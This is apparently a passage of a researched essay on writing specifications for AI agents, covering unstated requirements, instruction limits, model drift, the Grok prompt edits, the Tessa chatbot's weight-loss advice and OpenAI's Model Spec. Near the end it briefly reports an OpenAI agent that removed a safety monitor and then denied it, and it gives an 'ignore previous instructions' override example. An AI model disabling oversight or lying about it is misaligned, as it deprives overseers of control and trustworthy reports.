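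Conditional requirements correspond only loosely to expert knowledge. One conditional requirement in the experiment was to explain technical jargon if the answer used any, which takes no expertise to think of. Still, an author who doesn't know the field can usually describe the ordinary case but is much less likely to know the exceptions.

A better model may include the visa reminder without being told to, since visa rules are widely available online. But it won't have a company's own rules unless someone provides them, as in the purchasing experiment by Kirchdorfer and colleagues.

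Yang and colleagues did not test knowledge of that kind. Every requirement came from a published prompt or from GPT-4o, and the annotators spent at most 20 minutes choosing among them. The annotators (computer science doctoral students, for the code task) judged which requirements seemed important for the task in general, and nobody asked a real travel agency or shop about its unwritten rules. The 41.1% therefore probably overstates how much a model can fill in for a particular organization.

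Newer models still have trouble with unstated requirements, even when the necessary information is available. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave agents simple requests in simulated settings that the agents could explore to find the hidden requirement. For instance, someone who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space doesn't want to lose active projects or files that have no backup. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. The researchers had discarded any scenario that every model passed, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often agents fail at everyday requests. It does suggest that agents in early 2026 did not yet routinely look for unstated limits.

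Stating requirements in the prompt can greatly improve a model's responses. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tests whether a model chooses the right kind of response to a user's preferences, such as a clarifying question, and whether the response contains what it should. The share of GPT-6 Astra's responses that passed both checks rose from 50.8% to 94.4% when the prompt spelled out the required content. The prompt author's knowledge is more valuable when a model follows instructions this well, because a rule the author supplies is likely to work.

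### Why testing does not reveal the missing rule

Most authors find missing requirements by reading a few outputs and fixing what looks wrong. Yang and colleagues give a formula for how many outputs someone has to read:

N = log(1 − c) / log(1 − a × v × s)

Here c is the desired chance of finding the problem, a is the share of examples to which the requirement applies, v is the share of those in which the model violates it, and s is the chance that the reader spots a violation. The formula treats the examples as independent. If a requirement applies to 20% of examples, the model violates it in half of those, and the reader always notices, the reader needs to read 29 examples for a 95% chance of finding the problem. That is a lot of reading for one requirement, and the author would have to repeat it after each change to the prompt or the model.

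The kitchen shop's case is much worse. Suppose one refund request in 500 comes from an account with code B7, and the agent always pays. A billing clerk would have to read about 1,500 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake. The product manager doesn't know what B7 means, so for her s is zero, and she could read a million requests without finding it.

Authors may also be more confident when they have less to check their work against. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that participants without explicit requirements overestimated the correctness of the generated code, while those with explicit requirements produced better code but judged it more cautiously. The product manager's confidence in her refund rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule is complete.

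### The cost of stating everything

Putting every requirement in the prompt can make a model less likely to meet them. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 met a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama.

Some requirements interfered with each other. For example, asking for an explanation that beginners could follow made the models less likely to describe how the code handled errors. About 11% of pairs conflicted in this way. Compliance with other requirements fell without an obvious conflict. GPT-4o's use of analogies and examples, for instance, dropped by 81.3 points. The researchers attribute such drops to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions. That is probably part of the reason, but the list for that task also capped the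 answer at 500 words, which may not leave room for an analogy when the answer has to cover 18 other things.

The researchers then had a program search for the best subset of requirements to state. On Llama, the resulting prompts were 41 to 45% shorter and raised accuracy by 3.8 points on average. Deliberately leaving out requirements can therefore help, but the program could choose which to omit only because it had the full list and a way to check every item.

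These models are now old. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI scheduled o3-mini and the earliest of the study's GPT-4o versions for shutdown on October 23, 2026, and it has since set January 14, 2027 for the other two. Newer models handle longer lists but still have limits.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules, mostly about words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. No model followed all 80 rules in more than 2% of essays. Writing the rules as a bulleted list, plain text, prose or a table made no consistent difference.

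Eliav counts only perfect answers, which is a much stricter measure than the average that Yang and colleagues report. If failures are independent, a model that follows each of 19 rules 85% of the time gets all of them right in only about 5% of answers. By the same calculation, Sonnet 5's 75% with 20 rules means following each rule nearly 99% of the time. Some of the improvement must come from Eliav's rules being simpler, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large.

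*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) found that failures are nearly independent, so small error rates compound as constraints are added. Vasileva's constraints were harder, such as avoiding a common letter throughout or writing an exact number of paragraphs. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, met all the constraints less than half the time once there were seven. Letting the model correct its answer, or choosing the best of five attempts, delayed the collapse by only one or two constraints.

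Tests with artificial rules, such as avoiding the letter "e", don't show that a system prompt can hold only six rules, because a shop assistant never has to follow rules like that. Tests with realistic instructions are more relevant, though they tend to use older models. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews this research. In one test that used the system prompts of real agents, even the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the instruction sets. In another study, a demanding task made models worse at following formatting instructions but hardly affected how well they followed prohibitions, which is mildly encouraging for a rule like "do not refund".

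The kitchen shop's prompt, with perhaps a dozen rules, easily has room for one about B7. The limit matters more for the long instruction files that software teams write, and for companies where every department wants its own paragraph in the prompt. Somebody then has to decide whose rules to include. An engineer can measure whether the agent follows a rule but can't tell how much harm leaving it out would do, so the departments need a say.

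### When the model changes underneath the prompt

*AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing company AI systems, calls a prompt a behavioral specification and warns that a newer model may interpret the same text differently. A model update can therefore change behavior even if the developer leaves the prompt alone.

Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3. After an update, compliance fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of the requirements left out of the prompt, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, product descriptions became 48% less likely to be easy to skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support. A shop that relied on those defaults would have had no reason to expect the change.

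Compliance with stated instructions also drifts between model versions, and this continued in 2026. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports the results of sending 300 instruction-following prompts to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score rose by 1.9 points, but performance on 8.3% of the prompts got reliably worse, by at least 20 points. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the average fell by 3.9 points, and performance on 13.3% of the prompts got reliably worse. Almost all of the second decline disappeared when format was scored more leniently. A customer reading the answer might not notice a difference, but software that expects an exact format could fail.

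Developers can't avoid these changes by staying with an old model, because the provider eventually switches it off. A company with more than a dozen products built on language models reports in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) that it has to migrate about every 12 months.

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, examined what developers do when a model is retired, using 5,139 code changes on GitHub, a site where developers store and share software. Most simply replaced the old model's name. Only 8% of the changes modified a prompt, 4.5% mentioned tests of the model's behavior in their description, and 11% added a line of code that checks something. These counts are rough because many of the changes were not real migrations. Kim estimates that 82% of real migrations came after the shutdown date. Providers send their warnings to the account that created the access key, so if a contractor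 created it, the organization using the agent may never see them.

Changes in model behavior complicate the advice to omit whatever the model already does. The model developer can change a default without knowing that a shop relies on it instead of stating the requirement in its prompt. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping a stable list of all requirements separately from the prompt. Whenever the model or the prompt changes, prompt developers would check the whole list and choose again which items to state.

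The list would also let the billing clerk and the lawyers maintain their entries without knowing anything about prompts, while an engineer decided which entries the current model needs to see. It would make testing more useful too. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models before they switch, but a representative sample of refund requests would probably contain no B7 account, so someone who knows about the B7 code has to add one.

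### Who can change a live prompt

Patsakis and colleagues describe the system prompt as the main means of control available to product teams. It is very easy to edit, and developers often keep poor records of their edits. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) cites a finding by Tafreshipour and colleagues that developers mentioned the prompt edit in the descriptions of only 21.9% of the code changes that included one.

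Where a company stores its prompts affects who can edit them. OpenAI let customers keep reusable prompts in an online dashboard, but it scheduled the feature for shutdown on November 30, 2026 and told customers to move the text into their application code. Companies normally keep a history of changes to code, and a colleague often reviews them. But a billing clerk is less likely to have access to the code than to a dashboard, so the move may give engineers more control over prompts.

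Sometimes an outside party makes the change rather than the deployer, as when a vendor altered Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot. The change to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, came from inside the company that made the model.

Early on May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that one user had asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, and another had asked about a baseball player's salary. xAI, which developed Grok, blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, the company said the change directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its policies and values. xAI did not name the person responsible.

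xAI already had a review process, which the editor had circumvented. The company announced additional checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch around the clock for problems that automated systems miss. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, so that the public could comment on every change.

This was the second such episode in three months. In February, Grok had briefly ignored sources that said President Donald Trump and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said at the time that an employee had changed the prompt without approval, thinking it would help.

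The May edit had more to do with authority than with missing knowledge. A second reader would probably have stopped it, because the problem was visible in the text. The same review would be little help with the kitchen shop's refund rule unless the reviewer came from billing.

Publishing a system prompt lets more people review it, but only if the published text is the text in use. In July 2025, xAI blamed a line in the system prompt for antisemitic posts by Grok. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this line did not appear in the published history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went into use.

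## Tessa: an eating-disorder chatbot changed by its vendor

xAI owned the chatbot whose prompt its employee altered. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, was in a weaker position because another company ran the chatbot on its website. The chatbot, Tessa, followed a script that psychologists had written to help prevent eating disorders. In 2022 the company, X2AI, now known as Cass, gave Tessa the ability to compose new answers. In May 2023, Tessa advised users who had mentioned eating disorders to count calories and lose weight.

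### A script by clinicians

Only about a fifth of people with eating disorders get formal treatment. According to KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?*, NEDA began funding a team under the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft in 2018 to look for ways technology could help the rest. The researchers already had an online prevention program that used cognitive behavioral therapy. The program worked better with a human moderator, but moderators cost too much for a large audience, so the team wanted a chatbot to do part of their job.

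In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (2022), Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues describe how they built and corrected Tessa. The chatbot was mainly rule-based. People wrote its responses in advance, and rules determined which one it gave. Its program, Body Positive, had an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as media images, exercise and critical comments. It was intended for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not have one. The team excluded women whose screening survey suggested they already had a disorder and gave them information about treatment, including how to reach NEDA's helpline.

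Even specialists could not foresee what users would write. Between September 2019 and May 2020, 2,409 people sent Tessa 52,129 comments. Every month, seven team members divided up the transcripts and read them without a checklist, flagging whatever seemed wrong to them.

One of the main problems was praise. Tessa was meant to be encouraging, so the script met most replies with a compliment. When Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one wrote, "When I was underweight and could see my bones." Tessa replied that it was "awesome" that the user could recognize a moment of confidence. When another user was asked for a small healthy eating goal and wrote "Don't eat", Tessa's reply included "pat yourself on the back". The compliments depended on users answering in the spirit of the question. The psychologists recognized the mistake as soon as it was in front of them, as did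 the experts who checked R1's configurations.

They replaced most of the praise with neutral statements. They also used a Cass algorithm that classified comments as positive, negative or unsure, so that Tessa could respond differently to each. The reply to "Don't eat" became "Thanks for taking the time to think about this". This no longer congratulates the user, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it still doesn't address the plan to stop eating.

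All this reading took at most 60 hours over six months, plus eight one-hour meetings. In the 26,305 lines of comments from March 10, 2020 onward, the team found only a few minor errors. That is encouraging, but the same people revised the script and judged the revision, and they did not measure how much the reviewers agreed with one another.

Cass's software could already interrupt the script. One user wrote that she was "only hurting myself with these conversations", meaning negative conversations about her body. The phrase set off Cass's crisis module, and Tessa asked her whether she had thought about taking her life. The researchers switched off the triggers they did not need and kept the crisis module. They could edit Tessa's wording themselves but needed Cass's engineers for deeper changes. They recommended reading transcripts regularly even after a program was "finalized", because a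 later change could introduce new problems.

The team also ran a randomized trial, reported in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022), that compared Tessa with a waiting list among 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. Concerns about weight and shape fell more in the group that used Tessa, and the difference remained after six months.

### The upgrade

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022, and Cass ran it free of charge. Later that year, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), Cass added an AI component to its chatbots, including Tessa. Michiel Rauws, Cass's founder and chief executive, called the change a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature". The feature used generative AI, so Tessa could now give answers that nobody had written in advance.

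This changed what the specification needed to contain. When Tessa could only choose among fixed responses, leaving weight-loss advice out of the script was enough to prevent it. Once Tessa could compose answers, someone had to write "Do not recommend weight loss". The clinicians would have been the obvious people to do so, but they had written for a system limited to fixed responses and had no reason to think that had changed.

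The trial's results no longer applied either. A model update can change how an agent follows an unchanged prompt, and Cass's upgrade was a much bigger change. In *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, Sharp, Torous and West (2023) warn against assuming that results for a rule-based chatbot carry over to an AI one, or from one version of an AI chatbot to the next. They also argue that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because of the algorithm that judged users' comments. As evidence, they cite Tessa's compliment to a user who had just written that she hated her appearance. But Chan and colleagues describe that reply as a standard line in the script, and they used the algorithm to make such replies less likely.

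The first known complaint came in October 2022. Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder organization, had screenshots in which Tessa recommended fruit over "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". Ostroff considered dividing foods into healthy and unhealthy a clear example of diet culture. The line soon disappeared, but its origin is still disputed. Rauws says it was pre-scripted and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team did not write it and that it was not part of their program. It may have come, though this is a guess, from one of the Cass platform's own prewritten modules.

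Rauws also says that in early 2023 NEDA reported an answer from the generative feature that was outside its guidelines, and that Cass dealt with it right away. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, says she does not know which incident he means. If Rauws is right, somebody at NEDA saw the new feature's output months before the public did, though that person may have mistaken it for another bad scripted reply.

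### The helpline

NEDA also had people who talked to patients every day. Its helpline had operated for more than 20 years and served nearly 70,000 people in 2022, with five or six paid staff and 90 to 165 volunteers. Abbie Harper, one of the paid associates, writes in Nonprofit Quarterly's *We Organized Our Nonprofit and Lost Our Jobs* that NEDA hired her and her coworkers because they had experienced eating disorders. In Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (2023), she adds that they trained the volunteers, monitored every emergency and took over conversations when necessary.

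On March 17, 2023, the associates voted 4–0 to join a union, according to NLRB's *National Eating Disorders Association* (2023). Two weeks later, NEDA told them it would close the helpline and lay them off, "with a transition to Tessa" around June 1. Harper calls this union busting. NEDA denies that the union had anything to do with it. Its managers said that calls from people in crisis had increased its legal liability, that the volunteers had no crisis training, and that people sometimes waited 6 to 11 days for a reply. Thompson later said the decisions about the helpline and Tessa were separate. Fitzsimmons-Craft said she had never intended Tessa to replace the helpline and that it was "a totally different service".

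A wait of more than a week is a serious problem, whatever NEDA's motives were. But Tessa's script was for adults without an eating disorder, and the researchers had counted on the helpline to be there for others. Katy Meta, a volunteer, recalled a suicidal girl who said she was 11 and whose parents had told her they "didn't believe in eating disorders". Announcing a transition to Tessa invited the people its designers had tried to keep out.

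The helpline's workers knew what callers asked. Faith Fischetti, a 22-year-old volunteer, tested Tessa with some of the questions she heard most often and got unrelated links. NEDA offered volunteers a role as testers only when it was already closing the helpline they had signed up for. It would have learned more by asking them a year earlier, when they had more reason to help and NEDA could still have acted on what they found.

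### May 2023

News of the helpline's closure led many people to use Tessa. The New York Times' *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its ‘Harmful’ Focus on Weight Loss* (2023) reports that Tessa received 28,000 messages over the Memorial Day weekend. About 5,000 people had used it in the previous 15 months.

One of the visitors was Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in the field who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood. She asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders, and it soon told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. It also mentioned skinfold calipers, which measure body fat. Maxwell replied that she had used them "back when I was in my eating disorder", and Tessa then suggested where to buy some.

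Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, told Tessa that she had gained weight, hated her body and had an eating disorder. Tessa's reply, quoted by Global News, described the same rate of weight loss as "safe and sustainable".

Maxwell says NEDA first called her account a lie on social media, then deleted the post after she sent screenshots (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*). NEDA took Tessa offline on May 30, less than 24 hours after receiving the screenshots. Thompson initially blamed "bad actors" who were trying to trick Tessa (Thorbecke, *National Eating Disorders Association takes its AI chatbot offline*). Some visitors probably were trying to provoke a bad answer, but Conason was testing Tessa with the kind of thing she typically hears from patients, which a chatbot for this audience has to be able to handle.

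### Why ordinary advice was harmful

A doctor might well recommend a modest calorie deficit to an overweight patient with no history of an eating disorder. For someone who has one, the same advice can worsen the illness. Conason compares it to telling an alcoholic that a few drinks are fine. Kendrin Sonneville, a public health researcher at the University of Michigan, explains that treatment teaches patients to trust their internal signals about eating, whereas counting calories makes them rely on external rules. *Why Diets Do Not Work*, a patient handout from the Centre for Clinical Interventions, warns that people come to see themselves as having succeeded or failed, because a rigid food rule can only be followed or broken.

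A patient's weight doesn't show whether they are in danger. Conason points out that the vast majority of people with eating disorders are not underweight, and that gaining weight can be a sign that treatment is working. Tessa therefore treated weight gain as a problem when a clinician might have welcomed it.

The advice was also risky for the people Tessa was meant to serve, who did not yet have an eating disorder. InsideOut Institute's *Dangerous Dieting* calls dieting a strong predictor of eating disorders and says that extreme restriction can make young females 18 times more likely to develop one within six months. Dieting may predict eating disorders without causing them, but a prevention program still has good reason not to recommend it.

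The clinicians' norm was thus an exception to a sensible general default. It resembles the conditional requirements that Yang and colleagues found models often miss when a prompt omits them. Tessa gave the general advice even though Conason had stated the diagnosis that made the exception apply.

Cass did have safeguards. Rauws said that the feature drew only on authoritative sources, kept to certain topics and told users to consult a professional. These are reasonable protections against false medical claims, but the weight-loss advice was a standard recommendation, of the kind a reliable source for the general public could easily contain, given to the wrong people. Cass lacked a rule against giving Tessa's users weight-loss advice, which anyone at NEDA could have supplied in one sentence. Thompson said afterwards that such content was against NEDA's policy and that the eating-disorder experts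 would never have scripted it.

Rauws also said the feature had departed from its guidelines only 0.1% of the time. If that rate applied to all 28,000 messages from the holiday weekend, it would mean 28 bad answers. The true number is uncertain because it depends on how many messages reached the new feature and whether the person counting saw calorie advice as a violation.

### Whether NEDA had agreed

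Thompson says that Cass made the upgrade without consulting NEDA or getting its authorization. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, she describes an arrangement to run Body Positive "with zero opportunity for generative programming". Rauws says that NEDA's contract covered the change and that Cass kept to its terms. Thompson also quotes an early message in which Rauws wrote that Cass was still trying to find out how "a closed system" had delivered such content. This message is hard to reconcile with his later explanation that Cass had added a generative feature the year before, unless he had not yet connected that feature to the content.

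The press accounts don't quote the contract, so we can't tell from them who is right. Perhaps the contract allowed upgrades in general and nobody at NEDA realized what this one involved. In that case Cass had contractual permission, but the people who understood the risk still had no chance to object.

NEDA could have protected itself by requiring clinicians' written approval for any change to how Tessa produced its answers. It could also have kept reading transcripts, as Chan and colleagues had advised. A psychologist who knew the script and read transcripts for a few hours a month would have had a fair chance of noticing sentences that were not in it.

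*Ethical Implications of AI-Powered Chatbots* (Branley-Bell, Feiner and Prossnegg, 2024) uses Tessa as a case study for the EU's AI Act. The Act calls for a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, but a prevention program like Tessa might not count as high-risk. In the United States, an organization in NEDA's position probably still depends mostly on its contract to find out about such a change.

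### A chatbot designed with patients

Researchers at Monash University in Australia gave clinicians and former patients a much larger part in designing ED ESSI, a chatbot that offers a single 30-minute session to people waiting for eating-disorder treatment. These users already have a disorder, unlike Tessa's intended users, so a bad answer could do more damage.

Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025), in *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists*, interviewed and held workshops with ten people who had recovered from an eating disorder and seven psychologists who worked in the field. They held separate workshops for the two groups so that the former patients could speak freely about bad experiences with professionals, including psychologists.

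The groups agreed on much but also made different requests. The former patients wanted the chatbot to state at the start that it was a robot, check in with users and offer breaks. They also wanted users to know that it would alert their doctor if it detected a serious risk. Psychologists asked for more hopeful wording and a clear statement that the chatbot was not a crisis service. They also suggested a template for a difficult exercise in which patients draw a diagram of what keeps their disorder going. If the finished chatbot detects a medical or psychiatric risk, it ends the session and instructs the user to seek help.

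Both groups strongly supported fixed responses as the safest choice, and some participants mentioned the harm that generative AI had done in mental health settings. The main weakness of the process is that the people designing the chatbot also ran the workshops, which may have discouraged harsh criticism. Another is that all the former patients had recovered, so they may have had better experiences of treatment than most patients.

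The team then tested ED ESSI in a randomized trial, which Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) report in *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*. Sixty people on waiting lists at Australian clinics completed the trial. Half used the chatbot, and the other half received links to information sheets on the same main topics. The trial excluded people at high medical or psychiatric risk.

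| | Chatbot | Information sheets |
|---|---|---|
| Average symptom score at the start (0 to 6) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| After one month | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| After three months | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Started treatment within three months | 28 of 30 | 21 of 30 |

The difference in symptoms was statistically significant. The chatbot group also improved more in anxiety and daily functioning. The paper's abstract also lists depression, but the full analysis found no significant difference between the groups in how depression changed over time.

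More of the chatbot group had started treatment by three months, which may explain part of the later gap but not the gap at one month, when about half of each group had started. However, everyone knew which group they were in, and people who have just used a new chatbot may report feeling better partly because they expect to. The trial also didn't compare ED ESSI with a chatbot written by psychologists alone, so it can't show how much the former patients' contributions added. It does show that a fixed script can be useful to people who are already ill.

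Some eating-disorder chatbots still use fixed scripts. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) evaluates another rule-based chatbot, which organizations in both countries have offered to the public. Such chatbots can't respond to much that their designers didn't anticipate, as Tessa's early transcripts showed, but clinicians can read every sentence before a patient does. This protects patients only while the responses stay fixed. The ED ESSI prototype ran on Dialogflow, a Google platform, so its designers also depended on a vendor.

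## OpenAI's Model Spec: general rules written by the model's developer

Unlike ED ESSI's designers, a company that builds its agent on a large language model can't approve every sentence in advance. It depends partly on the model developer, whose training shaped the model's behavior before the company wrote a prompt. OpenAI describes the behavior it trains for in its Model Spec, a public document first released in 2024. The Spec covers ChatGPT and the applications other companies build on OpenAI's models. The people who write it therefore influence far more conversations than someone who writes a single system prompt, but they know much less about each one.

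### Who writes the Spec

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes an open internal process. Anyone at the company can comment or propose a change, and dozens of people have contributed text. Many more people from research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal, communications and other functions give input, and a broad group of them approves the final version. OpenAI involves so many people because, it says, nobody can keep all the intended behaviors, the training process and the consequences in their head. It was pleasantly surprised that real consensus is often possible, especially once people write down a tradeoff precisely enough to see where they disagree.

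OpenAI describes much of the work as translation, in which staff make existing decisions about behavior and safety simpler and more consistent. Knowledge engineers did similar work for expert systems, except that the experts here are mostly colleagues. Outsiders can contribute through feedback forms, published criticism and public surveys, but OpenAI's staff decide what goes in. They are well placed to notice that a rule is illegal or that the model can't learn it, but much less likely to notice that a rule conflicts with how a hospital ward or a billing office works.

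Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers have little independent guidance on writing model specs, and they list eight open problems.

### The chain of command

A model receives instructions from several parties, and these sometimes conflict, so OpenAI ranks them in a **chain of command**. The chain has five levels in the October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the text from that period with the October 29, 2026 revision and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

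OpenAI uses "developer" to mean a customer who builds an application on its models, such as the kitchen shop or the shop's vendor. A "system message" comes only from OpenAI, so the shop's system prompt would count as a developer message.

| Level | Source of the instructions | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in a system message | OpenAI |
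| Developer | The company that builds the application, plus some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI; the company can also replace the defaults |
| User | The person using the application, plus some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI and the company; the user can also replace the defaults |
| Guideline | The Spec | The company or the user, even by implication |

The model is supposed to work out what to do as follows:

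1. It collects every instruction that might be relevant, from the Spec and from the messages in the conversation.
2. It gives each instruction the rank of its source.
3. It drops any instruction that conflicts with the wording or the intent of a higher one, any that a later message at the same level has replaced, and any that looks like a mistake.
4. It follows the rest. If two root principles conflict, it defaults to doing nothing.

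Suppose a customer asks the kitchen shop's agent for a 70-dollar refund and tells it to ignore its previous instructions. The shop's refund rule has developer rank, which is higher than the customer's user rank, so the model still follows the rule and passes the refund request to a supervisor.

Web pages, quoted text and tool results have no authority of their own. This protects the model from strangers who hide commands in a document, but it also creates a problem for the shop. Suppose a billing clerk had typed "Do not refund" into the account notes instead of B7. The agent reads those notes through a tool, so by default the clerk's sentence is only information. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 revision lets a model give relevant tool results implicit authority in some cases, if that fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. A sensible model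 might therefore stop and ask. But the product manager's rule to refund at once has developer-level authority, so the clerk can rely on her note only if the system prompt includes an instruction to follow it.

### Hard rules, defaults and side effects

OpenAI calls the root and system instructions hard rules. Most of them prohibit something, such as helping to cause a catastrophe or direct physical harm. The company tries to keep them few because they bind everyone who uses its models.

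Most of the other instructions are defaults, the model's best guess at what people want when nobody has specified a preference. Some defaults are easier to change than others. A user can change the model's tone by implication. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. Changing the default of truthfulness takes an explicit instruction, because OpenAI doesn't want the model to depart from the facts because of a hint.

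In September 2025, OpenAI added principles for agents that take actions in the world. The agent and the user should agree on which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must stop and ask. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to arrange a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, and asks whether that sounds right. Within the agreed limits, the agent should act in proportion to the task, avoid unpleasant surprises and prefer steps that are easy to reverse. Before a step it can't reverse, it might make a backup or do a trial run.

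Another example shows how such a default can guide the model when a company's instructions leave something out. A user asks the model to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and to delete promotional messages from the past six months. The request might come through an email company's app whose system prompt doesn't mention deletion because nobody at the company thought of it. In OpenAI's preferred response, the model offers to list the newsletters before unsubscribing and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them, so that the user could still find an airline voucher if one of the messages contained it.

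The same default would be a mistake at a company whose privacy policy requires it to delete customers' messages after six months. Somebody has to put that policy into the prompt, and they are more likely to do so if they know that the model tends to archive messages rather than delete them.

The October 2026 revision moved the guidance on side effects from root to user level, so deployers and users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move but reports an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no functional difference given what users could already do. Under a related rule that remains at root level, the model must treat side effects as real, even if the situation looks like a test, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise.

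A default protects a deployer who forgot to write a rule more than one who wrote a bad rule. Although OpenAI counts spending money as a side effect, this guidance probably wouldn't keep the kitchen shop from paying the customer with the B7 account, because the product manager has explicitly told the agent to pay.

### What a general document cannot know

OpenAI is fairly open about the Spec's limits. The Spec describes intended behavior and leaves out the details of training. It covers the model but not other parts of the product, such as monitoring and memory. OpenAI usually writes it for a point between the present and three months ahead, so the models lag behind the text. Training can also teach the wrong lesson, and it can't cover every situation users create. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI repeated this admission in October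 2026, a week after disclosing that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

OpenAI measures part of this gap with a set of test scenarios meant to show how well models follow the Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). In Easterbrook's terms, this is mostly verification, so a model could pass every test and still do harm in a workplace where the Spec's defaults don't fit.

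For deployers, the most important limit is how little context the model has. OpenAI writes that the model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction and "rarely knows the user's full situation". It also usually has no information about what will happen to its answer or what safeguards exist elsewhere. When a request comes through another company's application, the model can't determine whether there is an end user separate from that company.

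OpenAI takes this as a reason to write more specific rules, since a rule makes the model more predictable when it lacks information. That is reasonable, but such a rule only guides how the model acts without the missing fact and doesn't supply the fact itself, such as what B7 means.

Under the October 2026 revision, models should make more use of the information available to them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new passage on weighing context, such as past conversations and memories, and a new default of following relevant social norms. Care, one of the five values, also includes following professional norms.

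This might have helped with a case like Tessa's. Conason told the chatbot that she had an eating disorder, and published clinical guidance explains why such patients shouldn't be given calorie targets, so a current model with these instructions would have a fair chance of withholding them. A user who didn't mention a diagnosis would have less protection. In the 2025 text, OpenAI tells the model that when an instruction is ambiguous, it should assume users have goals and preferences like those of an average, reasonable person. That assumption is unsafe on an eating-disorder charity's website, and only the deployer can correct it in advance.

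### Anthropic's preference for judgment

Anthropic also regards missing context as a main source of trouble. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) attributes most foreseeable failures to harmful values, a lack of wisdom, or limited knowledge, including limited knowledge of the context the model is working in. But Anthropic responds differently, setting a few absolute prohibitions and otherwise preferring to cultivate good judgment in its model, Claude, over giving it strict rules. Anthropic grants that rules are more predictable and harder for a manipulative user to get around, but argues that they don't anticipate every situation and can produce bad results when a model follows them rigidly.

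OpenAI writes its document mainly for people, who need to understand and debate the rules, while Anthropic writes primarily for Claude and explains its reasons at length. Fewer people seem to have shaped Anthropic's document. Mowshowitz, in *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, names Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, both philosophers by training, as the people who drove the work.

Anthropic calls a company that builds on Claude an "operator" and asks Claude to treat it roughly as an employee would treat a fairly trusted employer. Claude should generally follow a strange or restrictive instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, even an unstated one. For example, an airline might tell its support agent not to discuss the weather. A new employee would probably guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays, and would follow the instruction.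 The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt Claude should give the operator.

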